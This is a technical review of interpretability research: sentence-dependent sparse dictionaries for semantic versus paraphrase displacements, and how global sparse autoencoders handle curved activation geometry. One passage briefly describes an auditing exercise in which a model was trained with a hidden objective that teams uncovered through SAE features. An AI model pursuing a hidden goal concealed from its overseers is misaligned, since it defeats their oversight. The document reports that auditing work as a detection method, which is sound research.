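The data consist of 1,400 anchor sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 meaning-changing edits, for a total of 64,093 sentences. For the anchor "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?", one paraphrase begins "What's the deal with battery storage", and one edit replaces "battery" with "capacitor". The paraphrases come in eight styles, such as casual, passive and verbose. The edits are of seven types, such as swapping an entity, adding a negation or changing a quantity. An anchor and its variants form a neighbourhood defined by the texts rather than by distance between activations.

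Ahtesham and Zhong ran the sentences through seven open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They took the last token's activation z from one layer of each model and standardised every entry to mean 0 and variance 1 over all the sentences. A semantic displacement, Δ_sem, is an edit's activation minus the anchor's. A nuisance displacement, Δ_nui, is a paraphrase's activation minus the anchor's.

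These displacements are large. In standardised coordinates, the average squared distance between the activations of two unrelated sentences is twice the number of entries, or 7,168 for Qwen2.5-7B. For the same model, 256 random perpendicular directions capture an average of 325 of the squared length of a nuisance displacement. Since that many random directions capture about 256/3,584 of any vector's squared length, the full squared length is about 4,550. Taking square roots, a typical paraphrase moves the activation about 80% as far as replacing the anchor with an unrelated sentence would.

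That is a problem for a geometric interpretation of the atoms. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, treats such displacements as small steps within the tangent plane of a curved surface. Steps of this size may be far too large for the tangent plane to approximate the surface well.

### Shared directions with local scales

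The dictionary for a sentence x is

A(x) = A₀ · diag(1 + r(x))

where the 256 columns of A₀ are atoms shared by all sentences. A small network computes r(x), a list of 256 numbers between −1 and 1, from the anchor's activation. Atom j is then (1 + rⱼ(x)) times column j of A₀, so a sentence can make an atom up to twice as long or shrink it almost to zero, but cannot turn it. This differs from a mixture of factor analyzers, where each region has its own directions. The dictionary isn't overcomplete either, with 256 atoms in a space of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

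A linear encoder computes 256 coefficients from a semantic displacement and keeps the 32 with the largest absolute values. Multiplying this code α by A(x) gives the reconstruction. The atoms are directions of change, whereas local coordinate coding uses stored points near the activation.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms, where d is the number of entries in an activation and K = 256:

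| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L_sem = ‖Δ_sem − A(x)α‖² | Errors in reconstructing an edit's displacement | 1/d |
| L_nui = average of ‖A(x)ᵀΔ_nui‖² | Responses of the atoms to paraphrases | 0.5/K |
| L_stress = average of ‖A(x)ᵀz − A(x)ᵀz_para‖² | Differences between the anchor's and the paraphrase's coordinates | 0.3/K |
| L_orth = ‖A(x)ᵀA(x) − I‖² | Overlap between atoms, and lengths other than 1 | 0.3/K² |

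The second and third terms are identical, as Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge, because z_para − z is Δ_nui. Together they form a single penalty with weight 0.8/K.

The first training stage learns a shared dictionary with r(x) fixed at zero. The second starts from that result and trains the scaling network, the encoder and A₀ together, which gives a locally scaled dictionary.

### Selectivity

The main measure is the selectivity ratio, S/T. For each edit, it divides ‖AᵀΔ_sem‖² by the average of ‖AᵀΔ_nui‖² over the paraphrases in the same neighbourhood, then averages the results over all edits. A ratio above 1 means the atoms respond more to edits than to paraphrases. The table gives the ratios for variants held out from training.

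| Model | Random | PCA | Reconstruction only | Shared | Locally scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| Llama | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Gemma | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.59 | 2.12 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.63 | 1.84 |
| GLM | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Falcon | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

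The "reconstruction only" dictionary has the same design but trains on L_sem alone. It reconstructs edits slightly better than the shared dictionary in every model but is hardly more selective than random directions. The selectivity therefore comes from the penalty on paraphrases. In Mistral, removing only L_nui or only L_stress lowers the ratio slightly, from 1.27 to 1.24 or 1.26, because the other copy of the penalty remains. Removing both lowers it to 0.69.

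Random directions score below 1 in every model, with ratios of 0.57 to 0.86. They capture the same expected share of any vector's squared length, so their ratio compares the sizes of the displacements. These values imply that a typical change of meaning moved the activation only about 75–93% as far as a paraphrase did.

This is less strange than it sounds, because swapping "battery" for "capacitor" changes one word, while a paraphrase can change the whole sentence, including the end, where the researchers take the activation. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found that sentences with the same grammatical structure but unrelated meanings have similar representations at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Paraphrases did too in the middle layers, but not in the early ones. In informal tests, Acevedo et al. also got a weaker signal from the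 last token than from several tokens combined.

However, the result depends on the texts. Ahtesham and Zhong also tested 210 pairs from another collection, in which paraphrases and edits both make small changes to the wording. On these pairs, random directions scored 1.32 in Qwen and 1.54 in Mistral, so changes of meaning moved the activation more than paraphrases did. The shared dictionary scored 1.61 and 1.68. Its advantage over random directions shrank from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.2 in Qwen, and from 1.9 to 1.1 in Mistral, so much of the measured selectivity may be specific to the kind of rewriting in the main dataset.

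The average also combines very different ratios for different types of edit. In the six models with a full breakdown for the shared dictionary, the ratio was 1.69–4.82 for negation but only 0.49–0.68 for swapped entities and 0.60–0.98 for swapped attributes. The atoms respond more to an average paraphrase than to the change from battery to capacitor, even though training penalised responses to paraphrases and rewarded reconstructing changes of meaning.

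### Reconstruction and sparsity

The shared dictionary's relative reconstruction error, ‖Δ_sem − Aα‖/‖Δ_sem‖, is between 0.68 and 0.77, so the code leaves roughly 47–59% of the squared length of Δ_sem unexplained. Sparse codes on a fixed PCA basis do almost as well, with errors of 0.69 to 0.79.

Ahtesham and Zhong take the stability of S/T across sparsity levels as support for sparse coordinates. In Llama, the ratio stays between 1.68 and 1.91 as the number of active atoms rises from 4 to 64. But the formula for S/T doesn't contain the sparse code. It uses AᵀΔ, which is computed with all 256 atoms however many the encoder keeps, so the sparsity setting can affect the ratio only through training.

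The reconstruction error is a better test. In Llama, the code explains about 16% of the squared length with 4 atoms, 31% with 16, 40% with 32 and 49% with 64. The gain per added atom shrinks, but the error does not level off at any of these sizes, as it would if most edits needed only a few atoms.

That also limits how useful the theorem of Joshi and colleagues is here. It applies to exact reconstructions and to codes with one entry for each concept that varies. These codes miss about half of the displacement. The dataset also covers 274 topics, and entity swaps alone could involve more than 256 concepts.

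### A simpler way to find selective directions

One baseline is missing. Dasgupta and colleagues maximise selectivity directly. They average ΔΔᵀ over the edits to get a matrix S_sc, do the same for the paraphrases to get S_sp, and solve

S_sc v = λ S_sp v

The solution with the largest λ is the direction with the highest ratio of squared movement under edits to squared movement under paraphrases. Solving this problem takes one matrix computation instead of 100 passes through the data.

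Their version is badly conditioned because it treats each neighbourhood separately. With ten paraphrases for fitting, S_sp has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions the denominator is zero in almost every direction. They add a small constant ε to every eigenvalue of S_sp to avoid dividing by zero, but the largest ratios then depend on ε. Ten edits can also produce at most ten positive values of λ. When they keep 32 directions, at least 22 carry no information about the edits, which may be why their results barely change between 10 and 32 directions.

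Pooling the neighbourhoods would solve both problems. Ahtesham and Zhong have about 16,700 training paraphrases, several times the number of dimensions. Applying the eigenvalue method to all of them would show whether learning a sparse dictionary achieves anything beyond choosing selective directions.

### Lengths and overlaps of the atoms

Halving the length of every atom and doubling every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty on paraphrases to a quarter. L_orth is meant to prevent this by keeping the atoms perpendicular and close to length 1.

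The weight on L_orth is far too small to keep the atoms from shrinking. Shrinking 256 perpendicular atoms from length 1 to zero raises the weighted L_orth by only 0.3/256, or about 0.001. In Qwen, the weighted penalty on paraphrases is about 10 for the PCA directions from which training starts, so shrinking the atoms removes far more penalty than it adds.

The published figures suggest that this happened. Qwen's edits have a squared length of roughly 3,200, and the code explains about half of it. If the atoms were perpendicular and had length 1, ‖AᵀΔ_sem‖² would be at least about 1,600. But multiplying the selectivity ratio of 1.63 by the average response to paraphrases, 10.75, gives only about 18, so the atoms must be around a tenth of the intended length.

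Rescaling all atoms equally doesn't affect S/T, but rescaling them unequally does. Suppose edits produce a squared response of 1 on each of two perpendicular atoms, while paraphrases produce 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second. The ratio is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Shortening the second atom to a tenth of its length, and multiplying its coefficients by 10, raises the ratio to 1.01/0.52 = 1.94 without changing the directions or the reconstruction. Some of the learned dictionary's selectivity may therefore come from atom lengths, and local scaling can change only those lengths. Computing S/T with every atom rescaled to length 1 would isolate the contribution of the directions.

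The loss also does little to keep the atoms perpendicular. A pair of unit atoms with an inner product of 0.9 adds only 0.000007 to it. When Ahtesham and Zhong removed L_orth, S/T changed by at most 0.01 in the two models they tested. Overlap matters because similar atoms can replace one another in a code. With 32 active atoms, the guarantee for matching pursuit requires a coherence (the largest absolute inner product between two unit atoms) below 0.016. Reporting the coherence of each trained dictionary would show how far it is from that condition, which L_orth can't show because it adds up all the pairs.

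### Five runs from one starting point

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that rotating a basis within its subspace leaves the PCA loss unchanged but generally destroys the sparsity of a code. A sparse dictionary could therefore have preferred directions, and training the dictionary repeatedly is one way to look for them.

Ahtesham and Zhong trained the shared dictionary five times on each model, with different random seeds. Atoms have no natural order or sign, so the researchers paired them between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total absolute cosine. They also measured subspace similarity, the average cosine of the principal angles between the two dictionaries' spans. The table gives the ranges over the seven models.

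| Comparison | Mean matched cosine | Matched atoms above 0.9 | Subspace similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained dictionaries | 0.66–0.77 | 24–47% | 0.81–0.89 |
| Trained dictionary and PCA start | 0.29–0.34 | 0.1–2.3% | 0.62–0.74 |
| Trained dictionary and random directions | 0.05–0.07 | 0% | 0.21–0.31 |

The random directions are a weak baseline because they lie mostly outside the trained subspace. A stricter control would compare two random bases of the same 256-dimensional subspace. Random cosines scale inversely with the square root of the dimension, so the value of 0.045 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions corresponds to about 0.18 in 256. The trained atoms' cosines are well above that too, so the atoms agree more than a shared subspace alone would explain, although even a cosine of 0.9 leaves an angle of 26°.

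However, all five runs start from the same PCA directions and the same encoder, and differ only in the randomness of training. If the loss has many equally good minima, runs that start at the same point may still end near the same one. Ahtesham and Zhong reply that the final atoms are far from the PCA start. This shows that the atoms moved substantially, but the shared start could still have led them to similar directions. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge that independent starts might give different directions, and they don't claim that the atoms are unique.

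Their own sparsity tests suggest that the results depend on the starting directions. With 32 active atoms, the reconstruction error in Llama was 0.772 from random starting directions, compared with 0.729 from the PCA start. In Gemma, the error was 0.028 higher with the random start, and S/T rose from 1.59 to 1.81. A proper test of uniqueness would match the atoms from several random starts. A close match is hard to achieve. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that SAEs on Llama 3 8B with different random starts shared only 30% of their features.

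Even a close match between two directions doesn't guarantee that they have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test on the model's output.

### Effects on the model's predictions

To test whether the codes affect predictions, Ahtesham and Zhong took 500 pairs of an anchor and an edit from each model. In the deletion test, they subtracted the code's reconstruction from the edit's activation, which should move the model's predictions towards those for the anchor. In the injection test, they added it to the anchor's activation. The score is

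R = 1 − KL(target ‖ changed) / KL(target ‖ original)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. R is 1 if the predictions reach the target and 0 if they get no closer.

With all 32 active atoms, median scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.29 for deletion and from 0.08 to 0.28 for injection. The controls used either inactive atoms, with the total change kept at the same length, or the active atoms with shuffled coefficients and random signs. Their median deletion scores ranged from −0.013 to 0.008. The effect also grew with the number of atoms. In DeepSeek, for example, it rose from 0.03 with one atom to 0.29 with 32.

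The code captures something that affects predictions, but the effect is modest. If the divergence grew with the square of the remaining displacement, codes that explain 41–53% of the squared length would score about 0.41–0.53. The scores may fall short of this partly because the intervention changes only the last token, so later layers can still use information about the edited word from earlier tokens. Replacing the last token's entire activation with the anchor's would show the highest score one could reasonably expect.

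The controls also omit the most informative comparison, which is with PCA codes. Both controls move the activation in directions largely unrelated to the edit, so their failure shows only that the code approximates the real displacement. PCA codes approximate it almost as well and might change the predictions just as much, so the interventions don't show any benefit from suppressing paraphrases.

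### What the local scales add

Local scaling improves both selectivity and reconstruction when training included other variants of the same anchor. A stricter test kept 284 of the 1,400 neighbourhoods out of training entirely. On these, the shared dictionary's S/T was between 0.96 and 1.76, with only DeepSeek below 1, and the locally scaled dictionary's was between 0.94 and 1.65.

Local scaling gave the higher S/T in all seven models on familiar neighbourhoods but the lower S/T in all seven on new ones, although its reconstructions stayed slightly better. This looks like overfitting, since the scaling network has about 2.5 million weights in the larger models and only 1,116 anchors to learn from. The test is fairly lenient, because the dataset has about five anchors per topic and most topics probably appear in both the training and test sets.

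Local scales also make sentences harder to compare. In a retrieval test, Ahtesham and Zhong computed 256 coordinates, Aᵀz, for each paraphrase and searched for the anchor with the most similar coordinates. The table gives the share of paraphrases whose top result was the correct one of 1,400 anchors. "Full activation" uses all the original entries.

| Model | Full activation | PCA | Shared | Locally scaled |
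|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.440 | 0.292 | 0.458 | 0.370 |
| Llama | 0.419 | 0.294 | 0.403 | 0.309 |
| Gemma | 0.384 | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.230 |
| Qwen | 0.287 | 0.204 | 0.291 | 0.228 |
| GLM | 0.411 | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.288 |
| DeepSeek | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.368 | 0.260 |
| Falcon | 0.403 | 0.258 | 0.314 | 0.241 |

The shared dictionary beats the locally scaled one in every model, and in two models it also beats the full activation. Local scales give each sentence its own units, which makes sentences harder to compare. Suppose two sentences both have coordinates (1, 1) in the shared dictionary, but one has scales of 1.5 and 0.5 and the other has scales of 0.5 and 1.5. Their scaled coordinates are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.6.

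Coordinates from two different charts have the same problem. When Ahtesham and Zhong applied the anchor's scales to both sentences, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.370 to 0.416, still below the shared dictionary's 0.458. The rest of the gap may come from the second stage of training, which also changes A₀.

### Letting the directions vary

Ahtesham and Zhong also tried dictionaries whose directions depend on the sentence, by adding a correction of rank 8 to A₀. One version used the corrected atoms directly, and another made them perpendicular again. S/T rose to between 5.6 and 40.6, but the reconstruction error rose to between 0.91 and nearly 1. In Llama, the first version had an S/T of 36 but explained only about 4% of the squared length of an edit. Because a dictionary can be very selective and still capture almost none of an edit, S/T means little without the reconstruction error.

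Ahtesham and Zhong conclude that scaling works better than turning in their setting, but not that the best directions are the same for every sentence. Their correction was restrictive because, before any re-orthogonalisation, it shifts all 256 atoms of a sentence within the same eight dimensions. The data also limit how local the directions can be. Each neighbourhood has only about ten training edits, and their displacements span at most ten dimensions, so a separate dictionary for every sentence would have to take most of its directions from elsewhere. Fitting one dictionary per subject area, using all the neighbourhoods in that area, would be a more feasible test because most of the 13 areas have over a thousand training edits.

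## How one global sparse dictionary fares when geometry varies

An ordinary sparse autoencoder uses the same set of atoms for every activation in a layer. A separate dictionary for each subject area would fit that area more closely, but its atoms would mean nothing outside it.

### The case for one dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) trace the use of one global dictionary to the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds and each activation contains only a few features, clustering a layer's activations only breaks the same features into pieces. They note that, in practice, SAE atoms respond in more consistent contexts than neurons do.

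Atoms with a fixed meaning are useful in investigations. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team prompted the model to misbehave, noted which SAE features became active, and looked up training examples that activated the same ones, which quickly led to the objective. With local dictionaries, the prompts and the training examples might fall into different clusters and have no atoms in common. Codes from different inputs are also easier to compare if they use the same atoms, as in the retrieval test where the shared dictionary outperformed the locally scaled one.

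The third argument is that training scales. Every activation helps train a global dictionary, whereas each local fit uses only the data in its own cluster. Researchers have trained SAEs with millions of atoms, and the loss falls predictably with size. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains this with a simple model. In this model, each feature is either fully present or absent, and the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). Each new atom captures the most common feature still missing, so with N atoms the loss from missing features falls as N^−α.

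Curved geometry alone does not rule out a single global dictionary, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. The test of the approach is whether the SAE's codes organise that geometry in a way people can use.

### Covering a circle with atoms

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1, that n atoms point in equally spaced directions around it, and that each point's code uses only the nearest atom. For a point at an angle θ from that atom, the best coefficient is cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ. Since θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −π/n and π/n, the mean squared error is

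½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n) ≈ 3.3/n²

Doubling the number of atoms therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

If two atoms can be active at once, four atoms are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. More atoms still help because they reduce the sum of the coefficients, which the SAE's training penalises. With n atoms, reconstructing each point exactly from two neighbouring atoms gives an average sum of (n/π) tan(π/n).

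| Atoms | Angle between neighbours | Error with the nearest atom only | Coefficient sum with two atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Michaud and colleagues saw this effect in trained SAEs. As the number of atoms grew, the loss on a circle kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of them, each active on a short arc. Together the atoms reconstruct the circle well, but no single atom represents it.

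Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of SAE at layer 19. For each curved set, such as colours or years, they added atoms one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the dimension of the space containing the set. The SAEs had many overlapping and partly redundant atoms, rather than a compact group spanning the whole set or a clean division into patches. For the set of years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

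### When curved sets crowd out rarer features

Atoms that cover a common curved set are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when n atoms cover it. If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its total number of atoms, N. If β is smaller, the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved set took up so many atoms that an SAE with 100 million of them found 3 million features.

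They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, since neither exponent is known. To estimate α, they ranked the atoms of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, by how often each was active. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. The slope in their model is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative, but α can't be negative in their model. They also give a more speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on the scaling laws of language models.

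They measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. This is probably too low for predicting where atoms go, because the measured loss includes a sparsity penalty that never falls to zero, and only the part of the loss that more atoms can remove affects their placement. On an m-dimensional surface, the spacing between atoms shrinks as n^(−1/m) and the error grows with the square of the spacing, so the removable part should fall roughly as n^(−2/m). That makes β about 2 for a circle, so the dictionary would soon stop adding atoms to a ring of weekdays. With α = 0.34, crowding out would require surfaces of at least six dimensions.

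When Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension. This is the strongest evidence against crowding out. Varying distances may also be the more realistic case, since real features vary in strength.

The encoder is a likely reason. Suppose a ReLU unit becomes active when an activation's projection onto its direction exceeds 0.9. At radius 1, the unit is active within 26° of that direction. At radius 2, it is active within 63°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every radius, and that arc is half the circle.

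Dense coverage should also leave many nearly parallel atoms in the dictionary. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at most about 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. But a cosine of 0.97 is an angle of 14°, and a circle would need 26 evenly spaced atoms for neighbours to be that close. Seven weekday atoms would be 51° apart, with a cosine of 0.62, so the 0.97 threshold would miss them.

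### What each encoder can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE encoder's design limits which concepts its atoms can isolate. The design determines the shape of the region in which an atom can be active, and an atom can isolate a concept only if the concept's activations fit a region of that shape. In a ReLU encoder, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU encoder, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero.

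This design cannot isolate a concept that is surrounded by others. For example, five equally common concepts might lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A unit is active at x if w·x + b is positive, so it detects the central concept only if b is positive. Its values at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to 2b, so at least one of them is positive, and the same is true of the other pair. Any unit that detects the central concept therefore responds to at least two others. At most a third of its activations are correct, which limits its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) to 0.5.

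Hindupur and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU in a two-dimensional experiment with clusters at different distances from the origin. Both scored 1 on a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but peaked at 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate.

The limit applies to single atoms. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that several ReLU units together can isolate a concept whenever no other points lie inside or on the edge of its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. In the example, four units each have a boundary halfway between the centre and one of its four neighbours, and only the centre activates all four. The code can therefore represent a concept even when no single atom does.

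A top-k encoder has a different weakness, because it uses the same number of atoms for every activation. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension.

Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the activation's distance to a set of stored points and gives weight only to the nearest ones. It scored 1 on both concepts in the two-dimensional test. Its training penalty multiplies each coefficient by the squared distance to the stored point, as local coordinate coding does, so a global dictionary can also produce local codes. But SpaDE relies on distance to separate the concepts, and the experiments used concepts that never occur together. If activations are sums of several concepts, SpaDE may need a stored point for every combination, much as a mixture of factor analyzers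 needs a region for each.

### Scaling across the layers of Gemma 2

If local geometry limits a global dictionary, SAEs should do worse in layers where the geometry is more complicated. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this with 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They started from a scaling law that OpenAI researchers had fitted at one layer of a GPT-4 model:

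L = A n^−α + B

Here L is the reconstruction error relative to the squared length of the activation, n is the number of atoms, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. The exponent α describes how fast the rest of the error falls as n grows, and differs from the α for feature frequencies. All three parameters depend on how many atoms are active, which is 50 in the main results.

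Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes (16K and 65K atoms in the smaller model, 16K and 128K in the larger). That is too few to estimate B, so the main analysis sets B to zero, and α is essentially the slope between two points. Among three layers of the 2B model, α ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, so quadrupling the dictionary cut the error by 15% at one layer and 27% at another.

Zaher and colleagues estimated the geometry from 50,000 activations per layer, using different text from the text on which they measured the error. They computed four quantities:

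- **Dimension** is the average of local TwoNN estimates.
- **Multi-scale curvature** compares neighbourhoods of 200 and 30 points. It is the increase in the share of variance outside the first r PCA directions, where r is the layer's median local dimension.
- **Tangent variation** is the average squared sine of the principal angles between tangent planes fitted at nearby points.
- **Heterogeneity** is the standard deviation of the dimension estimates within a neighbourhood.

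Multi-scale curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent α. When the researchers predicted each layer's exponent from a fit to the other layers, curvature gave an R² (where 1 is perfect prediction) of 0.98 in the 2B model and 0.87 in the 9B model, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for dimension. A curvature relationship fitted to one model also predicted the other model's exponents, with an R² of at least 0.92.

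Geometry changes gradually with depth, as do many other properties of the network, so depth is an obvious confounder. The researchers therefore left out whole blocks of adjacent layers, plus one layer on each side, and compared geometry with curves that depend only on depth.

| Predictor | 2B, fit to all layers | 2B, left-out blocks | 9B, fit to all layers | 9B, left-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
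| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Cubic spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Depth curves fit the known layers very well but fail to predict new blocks, while geometry still predicts them. In another control, the researchers shifted the sequence of exponents along the layers, which kept it smooth but broke its alignment with the geometry. The true alignment was better than every shifted one, giving p-values of 0.038 and 0.024, the lowest possible with 26 and 41 positions. Measuring the error on Wikipedia text instead of web text hardly changed the exponents.

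These controls make it unlikely that geometry is only a proxy for depth, but the depth curves are an easy baseline to beat. They are extrapolated into the missing block, whereas the geometric predictors are measured in the missing layers. A non-geometric measurement from those layers, such as the average length of the activations or the error of the smaller SAE, would be a fairer baseline. In a further test, neither depth nor geometry could predict the variation that the other left unexplained.

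It is also unclear whether the best predictor measures curvature. Pure noise, equally strong in all 2,304 dimensions of the 2B model, would have a multi-scale curvature of about 0.28 with r = 20, because 20 directions describe 30 random points much better than they describe 200. SAEs also scale worse on noise. Zaher and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which the exponent was 0.04 on Gaussian noise and about 0.26 on GPT-2 activations. A layer with more noise-like variation would therefore seem more curved and scale worse even if it had no curvature. Repeating the analysis on Gaussian points with each layer's covariance would show how much of the relationship remains without curvature.

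Incomplete training is another possible confounder. The 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens. The million-atom SAEs were trained on 16 billion, about a quarter of what they would need for comparable convergence. If SAEs converge more slowly in some layers, α partly reflects that difference in convergence.

To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues varied them independently across 150 artificial surfaces, with dimensions from 4 to 16. They trained top-k SAEs with 32 active atoms on these surfaces, using the same training rule at every size. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in the scaling exponent, while curvature explained only 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the largest SAE's error, at 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces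 almost perfectly.

This is good evidence that both properties can matter, although the surfaces contained no noise and so don't test the alternative explanation for Gemma. It also suggests why curvature predicted α so well in Gemma. Among the six layers with enough SAE sizes to estimate B, those with higher dimension and curvature also had higher B. In the 2B model, including B made α nearly the same at all three layers (0.38–0.40), so the apparent differences in α came from the remaining error. However, with only three layers per model, the ordering would match in both models by chance one time in 36.

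Even with a single active atom, the error on any smooth, bounded surface approaches zero as the dictionary grows, because with enough atoms one of them will point almost exactly at each activation. On a circle, for example, the error with n atoms falls as 3.3/n². This contradicts Zaher and colleagues, who also argue that, when few atoms are active, curvature leaves an error that even infinitely many atoms can't remove. But the error can fall extremely slowly. At a rate of n^(−2/m), where m is the surface's dimension, halving the error on a 20-dimensional surface takes about 1,000 times as many atoms, and a trained encoder may do worse than this ideal code. The paper's conclusion makes the weaker claim that larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly over the sizes people can train, which fits both the data and this calculation.

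### Recovering curved sets by clustering atoms

If an SAE covers a curved set with many atoms, grouping the atoms afterwards might reveal the set. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that atoms covering the same ring should point in similar directions. They clustered atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations using only the atoms in one cluster, and ran PCA on the results.

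In GPT-2, this gave rings of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it gave rings of weekdays and months. Each ring appeared most clearly in the second and third PCA directions, while the first measured intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone. The researchers had picked out the rings by eye, but an automatic score for patterns that don't split into simpler parts ranked the three GPT-2 clusters 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

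Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the rings by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on a ring fitted to the task, and replaced everything outside the ring's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

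At layer 8, the plane found by clustering SAE atoms from that layer shifted the model's output toward the new answer by 2.01 logits, nearly as much as the fitted ring's 2.58. At layer 6, the same plane still produced a shift of 2.32 logits, while the ring fitted at layer 8 had no effect. However, having a ring doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 has a ring for weekdays but answered only 8 of 49 prompts correctly.

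Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes with this method, and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their clustering had missed them. Li and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for more structure, starting with parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They found mostly noise, but the parallelograms became clearer in the model's activations after they removed irrelevant directions such as word length. Some improvement was to be expected, because their method chooses directions to separate known word relations.

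The evidence was better at a larger scale. Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 atoms by whether they were active in the same passages, and compared this with a grouping by direction. The two groupings agreed more than they did after shuffling, by 954 standard deviations, and one group was active mainly on code and mathematics. This shows that the groupings are related, but the relationship could still be weak, because with so many atoms even a weak one would be highly significant.

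Bhalla and colleagues later found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to which atoms belong to the same curved set. They took the three most relevant atoms for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, and compared five ways of grouping the nine. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three sets, understandably, because atoms that span a surface together can be at right angles, like the four atoms that reconstruct a circle, and atoms on distant parts of a surface need not be similar. Nine atoms are a small test, but the result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, since atoms for the same broad topic can point in related directions even if those directions don't show which atoms share a surface.

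Grouping by activity worked better. One successful measure was simply how often one atom is active when another is. The other was the Ising model from physics, which assigns a pattern of active (sᵢ = 1) and inactive (sᵢ = −1) atoms a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each atom is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two atoms after allowing for the others. Atoms that reconstruct a surface together have a positive J, while atoms that cover separate patches have a negative one, because they are rarely active together. Both signs can therefore reveal a shared surface.

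Applied to a whole SAE, this method recovered sets for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe it as a workaround. Many atoms respond to more than one concept, which makes the links between atoms less clear, and grouping cannot recover a surface that the SAE covered badly.

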